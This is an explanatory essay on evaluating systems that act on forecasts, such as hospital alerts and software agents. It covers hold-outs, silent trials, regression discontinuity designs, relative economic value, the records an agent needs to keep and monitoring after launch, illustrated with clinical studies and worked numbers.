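Holding a seat on a later flight can't stop the first flight from being cancelled, so if the first flight leaves on time, the agent's alarm was false. But when a nurse responds to an alert and the patient stays well, the record doesn't show whether the response prevented a crisis or no crisis was coming.

Suppose three hospitals each get 100 alerts and staff respond to all of them.

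| Hospital | Would have got worse without a response | Got worse after the response | Apparent accuracy of the alerts | Crises prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: good forecast, effective response | 50 | 10 | 10% | 40 |
| B: good forecast, useless response | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 |
| C: poor forecast, useless response | 10 | 10 | 10% | 0 |

The hospitals' records contain only the two middle columns of figures. Anyone judging the alerts by those columns would rank B first and see no difference between A and C, although only A helps its patients. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, warn that the models with the most successful treatments may have the lowest measured accuracy.

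To learn whether acting helps, someone has to observe or estimate what happens when the system doesn't act.

### Replaying past forecasts

The easiest test is to run the system on old forecasts and compare its choices with what happened. This works well when no one's actions could have affected the event, as with a river's height. The test should use the forecasts as originally issued, with a threshold chosen beforehand, and include the quiet periods, which the replay of Cyclone Kenneth left out.

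If people did affect the outcome, the old records show the results of their choices, and a different rule would have produced different results. *AI as an intervention* recommends "off-policy evaluation", which uses old records to estimate how a new rule would have performed. One common version gives extra weight to cases in which staff happened to do what the new rule would have done. If doctors treated one in five patients of a certain kind, and the new rule would treat all of them, each treated patient counts five times.

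The method fails if doctors never treated such patients, because there are no treated cases to weight. Its results are also misleading if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons nobody recorded. A replay is therefore a good way to reject bad systems, but passing one is only weak evidence that a system can be trusted with consequential actions.

### Running silently beside existing practice

In a silent trial, the system makes live forecasts but nobody sees or acts on them. The outcomes therefore reflect existing practice, in which people may already often act early.

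Silent trials often reveal faults that tests on old data missed. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for this, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

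*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was actually wrong with the patients. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials. McCradden, who leads a project to write some, would like the trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

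A silent trial can't show whether people would respond to the forecasts or whether their response would help. It is also a poor guide to which offers of help people would accept. Suppose an assistant silently predicts that its user wants a meeting in the calendar. If the user then adds it, the prediction was right. If the user doesn't, they may not have wanted it, or they may have forgotten and would have welcomed the offer.

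### Randomising when the system acts

An organisation that plans to use a system everywhere can still choose at random who gets it first. The cash trial in Bangladesh and Nepal did this with villages, and the Saudi sepsis trial did it with hospital wards.

Comparing the early groups with those still waiting is fair only if the early groups don't affect the others. For example, nurses who work on two wards may take new habits from one to the other, which would make the alert look less useful than it is. The design is also poor at measuring effects that take years to appear, because the waiting groups eventually get the system too.

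A staggered rollout also needs a reasonable number of groups. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert that Stanford Hospital introduced in one unit in January 2021, a second in May and two more in October. With only three start dates, a wave of Covid could easily be mistaken for an effect of the alert.

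Comparing results before and after a launch, without a waiting group, is even riskier. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes an evaluation by Verma and colleagues in which deaths appeared to fall after the launch. When they accounted for changes in a comparison group, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

The same idea can measure the value of lead time for a software agent. The agent could act at once in half of its cases, chosen at random, and an hour later in the rest. If the outcomes are equally good, it can wait for better forecasts.

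### Random hold-outs near the threshold

Suppose a system produces 1,000 alerts near its threshold. It randomly selects 100 as a hold-out, on which it doesn't act, and acts on the other 900. If 20% of the hold-out alerts end badly, compared with 12% of the rest, acting seems to prevent 8 bad outcomes in every 100 alerts.

To see how far chance could have affected that figure, take the variance of each rate, add the two and find the square root:

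√(0.12 × 0.88/900 + 0.20 × 0.80/100) ≈ 0.041.

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus about twice this, or roughly 0 to 16 points. Acting might prevent a bad outcome in about one case in six, or in none. Having 900 cases in the other group does little to narrow the interval, because 93% of the estimate's variance comes from the 100 held-out cases.

A more precise answer requires holding out more cases. The last column of the table shows how many extra people would be harmed if acting prevents 8 bad outcomes in 100.

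| Alerts | Acted on | Held out | 95% interval, in points | Extra bad outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 0 to 16 | 8 |
| 4,000 | 3,600 | 400 | 4 to 12 | 32 |
| 1,240 | 620 | 620 | 4 to 12 | 50 |

An even split reaches the same precision as the 10% hold-out in less than a third of the time, but it results in 18 more bad outcomes. The slower test is better if the action probably works, but the faster one is better if the action may be useless or harmful, because during the slower test the system would take thousands of needless actions before anyone found out.

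The test has to choose at random which predictions are acted on. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports on 2,906 hospital patients who triggered an alert. Among those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours, 1.06% (about 15 patients) had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% (about 31) of the rest. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone came, would have counted among the rest. A handful of such cases could account for much of the difference, and statistical adjustment for age or illness wouldn't correct for them.

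#### Why the threshold is the best place

Holding out a case does the least harm near the threshold, where acting and not acting are about equally good. In the earlier example, acting costs 20 and avoids a loss of 100, so the threshold is 0.2. Compared with acting, not acting loses 2 on average at a probability of 0.22 and 40 at 0.6.

*Multivariate Tie-breaker Designs* (2022) describes a design that takes advantage of this. The system always acts above an upper cutoff, never acts below a lower one, and chooses at random in between. In the example, the cutoffs could be 0.15 and 0.25, so that no random choice would cost more than 5 on average. Acting on some cases below the usual threshold also shows whether the threshold is too high, which an ordinary hold-out can't do.

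A wider band gives more information but requires more choices that look wrong at the time. The results also apply only within the band, because an action that does nothing for people at moderate risk may still save those at high risk.

### When withholding action is wrong

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) argues that it can be unethical not to have a hold-out. It discusses a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Without a hold-out, retraining the score would hide the risk in the same way as for sepsis models. The error would then affect every woman, whereas a hold-out confines the harm to the women in it.

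They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the total loss from using hold-outs need grow no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the number of people the score serves. For a population eight times as large, the loss would be only four times as large. The loss from an inaccurate score grows in proportion to N, so hold-outs are easiest to justify for systems that serve many people.

This argument is convincing for a medical score, because a doctor still examines the held-out patient and can offer every treatment. It is much weaker when being held out means going without the action itself. Nobody should randomly withhold an earthquake alert, which takes almost no effort to obey, or ignore a credible threat against a school. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, conclude that holding patients out may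 be unjustified, even with their consent, if it could seriously harm them. Relying on volunteers also makes the sample less representative.

A hold-out is easiest to defend when informed people disagree about whether acting helps, or when a mistake does little harm. In other cases, an agency that can't help everyone at once can instead randomise the order in which it helps people. A system can choose at random between two reasonable actions, such as a phone call and a visit. It can also provide extra help, for example by sending a random sample of the cases it would normally dismiss to a second reviewer.

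Extra reviews won't reliably reveal very rare misses, though. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a billion users, reviewers correctly dismissed 99,000 harmless people but also dismissed 18 who were planning an attack. A random sample of 1,000 dismissed cases would usually include none of the 18.

### Comparing cases just above and below the threshold

A fixed threshold sometimes makes a hold-out unnecessary. If a hospital sends an alert at a score of 65, patients who score 64.9 and 65.1 are nearly alike, but only the second group gets the alert. A jump in outcomes at 65 is then probably the alert's effect. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

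*Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2025) illustrates the method with a study of 156,028 emergency patients who had a blood test for a suspected clot in the lung. Patients above a cutoff were much more likely to get a scan that uses an injected dye, which doctors feared might damage the kidneys. They were also about ten years older on average than those below it, so simply comparing the two groups would have been unfair. Patients close to the cutoff were much more alike in age, and comparing them showed no sign of lasting kidney damage from the dye.

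A regression discontinuity design assumes that nobody can deliberately move a case across the cutoff. If reviewers at a chatbot company raise the risk rating of users they already want to report, users just above the cutoff will differ from those just below. Cattaneo and Titiunik recommend checking whether background characteristics such as age jump at the cutoff, and whether an apparent effect also shows up at other cutoffs, where nothing changes.

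The design also needs far more data than a randomised trial. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) cites a calculation that a fully randomised trial is four times as efficient when scores are spread evenly and the threshold is in the middle of their range. Randomly choosing whether to act in cases near the threshold recovers part of that efficiency.

The Stanford alert asked a nurse and a doctor to discuss any patient whose score reached 65. To evaluate it, Gallo and colleagues compared patients above and below that threshold, using the 963 whose highest score was within 7 points of it. The alert reduced the combined rate of emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1). It had no clear effect on deaths. They repeated the analysis on patients whose scores had been calculated without sending alerts,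 and found no significant jump at 65.

#### When an alert changes later scores

The Stanford computer recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes, and the researchers used the highest one. This can cause problems because the highest score may come after an alert has changed the patient's care. Hait (2026) calculates the size of the problem in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*.

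Suppose every patient has two scores, and the first barely crosses the threshold. Some patients would have become very ill, but treatment keeps their second score low, so their highest score stays just above the threshold. Others would have stayed well, but closer monitoring picks up more problems and raises their second score, so their highest score moves further above the threshold. The group just above the threshold then contains too many patients who would have become very ill without treatment. In Hait's example, an alert that reduces the risk of a bad outcome by 4 percentage points appears to increase it by 1.

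Neither a larger sample nor a narrower band around the threshold helps. The usual check for a jump in the number of patients at the threshold can also miss the problem, because as many patients may join the group as leave it. One remedy is to compare patients by their first score, which gives the right answer if early and late treatment work equally well.

Hait doesn't reassess the Stanford results. Gallo and colleagues had recognised the risk, but they found little delay between patients' first alert and their highest score, and expected any bias to make the alert look less effective. Hait shows that the bias can also make an alert look more effective than it is.

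Changing the threshold or the model creates a different problem, because one patient's outcome can then affect the next patient's score. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by calculating the score each patient would have had under every earlier version of the system. In one simulation, the method estimated that a referral raised clinic attendance by 24.0 percentage points, when the true effect was 24.7. The method works only if the hospital has kept every old model and threshold.

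### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

Before choosing among these designs, a developer may want to know whether predictions affect the outcome at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that someone can run before training a model:

1. Give each case a prediction of "yes" or "no" by the toss of a coin.
2. Let people respond to the predictions as they normally would.
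3. Count how often the event happens in each group.
4. Use a chi-squared test, which measures whether the two rates differ by more than chance would explain.

The coin toss is essential because a real model predicts "yes" mostly for cases that were already at high risk. Without the coin toss, the two groups would differ even if the predictions had no influence. Unlike a hold-out, which randomises the action, this test randomises the prediction, so it can detect effects that don't pass through the system's own action, such as bank customers changing their habits after seeing their credit score.

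If the event happens at a rate of a in one group and b in the other, the paper estimates the number of cases needed in each group as

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

For rates of 20% and 12%, that is about 161 cases in each group. This is too small for planning a test, because an average result would only just reach significance and about half of all tests that size would miss the effect. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 330 cases in each group.

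Gower-Winter and Krempl added artificial effects to six public datasets, on subjects such as diabetes and loans, and the test generally detected the large ones. When they simulated the simplest kind of effect, the test missed very small differences even with 10,000 cases in each group.

The paper also uses real data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website that had randomly placed recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014), but not detectably in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's data was so small that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only about half the time. This is a useful demonstration of the statistics, but an item's position on a page isn't really a prediction about the customer. The paper found no existing dataset designed to study the question.

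The test can also miss a real effect. If a prediction helps half of the people and harms the other half equally, the overall rates in the two test groups will match. Random predictions are acceptable only where a wrong one does little harm. They would suit an assistant's suggestions but not a sepsis score, because doctors would see "low risk" for half of the dangerously ill patients.

### Scoring the decisions

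Accuracy can be a misleading measure of success even when the record of outcomes is fair. Suppose an event happens on 10% of days, and a system acts on 80% of those days and 10% of the others. The system makes the right choice 89% of the time, while never acting would be right 90% of the time. It therefore scores worse than doing nothing, even though it acts on most of the days when the event happens.

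Meteorologists use relative economic value, which measures how much of the possible saving a forecast achieves:

V = (cost without a forecast − cost with the system) / (cost without a forecast − cost with a perfect forecast).

Without a forecast, a user's cost is the lower of the cost of always acting and the cost of never acting. The table applies the formula to the system above for two users who would each lose 100 in an event and can avoid the whole loss by acting.

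| Average daily cost | Acting costs 20 | Acting costs 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never act | 10 | 10 |
| Follow the system | 5.4 | 10.5 |
| Perfect forecast | 2 | 5 |
| Relative economic value | 0.58 | −0.10 |

For the first user, the system achieves 58% of the possible saving. The second user should ignore it.

The measure also shows how much users gain from probabilities instead of a yes or no. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares a single forecast with an ensemble from an AI weather model. One day ahead, the single forecast was useful only if acting cost between about 6% and 56% of the loss, while the ensemble was useful from 1% to 89%.

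Published values tend to make a system look better than it is. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) notes that its figures are for the best threshold at each cost-loss ratio, which researchers pick after seeing the results. An agent with a fixed trigger should be scored at the threshold it uses.

The formula also requires knowing on which days the event would have happened without any action. That is easy for road ice. For sepsis or crime, it is easier to compare the average cost of the cases in which the system acted with the average cost of the held-out cases, which doesn't require deciding which alerts were false. If acting costs 3 and a bad outcome costs 100, the 900 cases in the earlier example cost 15 on average and the held-out cases cost 20. The saving is 5 per alert, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 13.

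Raeth and Ludwig also check the loss a system predicted against the loss that followed. If an agent predicts an average loss of 15 per decision and the actual average is 25, its estimates of either the risks or the consequences are wrong, even if each choice looked sensible.

### What the system has to log

All of these tests require the right records. The table lists what an agent should save, using the example of the flight that may be cancelled.

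| What to record | Example | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast, time and model version | 30% chance of cancellation, at 18:00 | To check calibration and replay the decision |
| Threshold in force | 3% for a refundable seat | To compare cases on either side of it |
| Action taken | Held a seat | To separate forecasts from their effects |
| Alternatives, and the chance each had of being chosen | Do nothing, 10% | To analyse hold-outs and estimate how other rules would do |
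| Later reversals | User released the seat at 09:00; fee $10 | To measure what undoing an action really costs |
| Outcome | Flight left on time | To score the decision |

The agent also has to save all this when it does nothing, or nobody will be able to count its misses. It should keep every forecast, because the highest one can mislead in the way Hait describes. It should record each forecast before the outcome is known, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards.

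Real records often lack the details needed to test such a system. At Stanford, the database mixed real alerts with silent test alerts that staff never saw, and it didn't show which patients had chosen comfort care only and so weren't eligible for the response. Gallo and colleagues had to include both the silent alerts and the ineligible patients. Chislett and colleagues note that most British healthcare settings lack the digital infrastructure to record what doctors did because of a score.

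This should be easier for a software agent, which can log its own actions automatically. The log will also contain its guesses about people, including wrong ones it never acted on. A record that an assistant thought its user might resign is sensitive even if the user never learns of it, so developers need to limit who can read the logs and how long they are kept.

### Changes after launch

A system that passes its tests can still get worse as the world changes. A small permanent hold-out shows what has changed. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the rate of bad outcomes rises from 12% to 18% among cases in which the system acts. The cause isn't clear from that increase alone. If the hold-out's rate has also risen, from 20% to 30%, the cases have become more dangerous and acting still prevents two fifths of the bad outcomes. If it is still 20%, the action has become much less effective,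 perhaps because staff have begun to ignore the alerts.

Small hold-outs are slow to show such changes, because a hundred cases are too few to reliably tell a 20% rate from a 30% rate. A developer can also watch for earlier signs of trouble, such as a jump in the number of alerts or in how often users reverse an action.

In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) compare several ways of monitoring a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. A check on the model's average accuracy is easy to understand, but it can miss a decline in one group of patients when an improvement in another group offsets it. A check for overconfident predictions in any group is more sensitive, but it may raise an alert about a very small group or a fault that was there from the start.

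Few organisations seem to have worked this out in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, update and retire the models they use.

### Harm to people outside the system

Most tests compare people the system serves with people it doesn't, which can make a harmful system look good. Suppose that in the earlier case of 150 passengers and 60 free seats, a developer gives agents to only 100 passengers, chosen at random. The agents take all the seats, so 60% of passengers with an agent get one, compared with none of the others. But 60 passengers would have got seats without any agents, so the agents changed who got a seat and produced no total benefit.

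The developer could avoid this by randomising whole flights and recording the outcome for every passenger, whether or not they have an agent. Police could randomise whole districts and also count crime in neighbouring ones, in case patrols only move crime there. A hospital could count deaths among all its patients, as the Saudi trial did, because a nurse who answers an alert leaves another patient waiting.

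Randomising groups takes more data because people in the same group tend to have similar outcomes. If each ward has 50 patients and 2% of the variation in outcomes is between wards, a trial that randomises wards needs about twice as many patients as one that randomises individuals. Some of the people harmed also appear in no record, such as a traveller who saw that the flight was full and never tried to book. To find them, someone has to decide before the test who might lose out, and then ask them.
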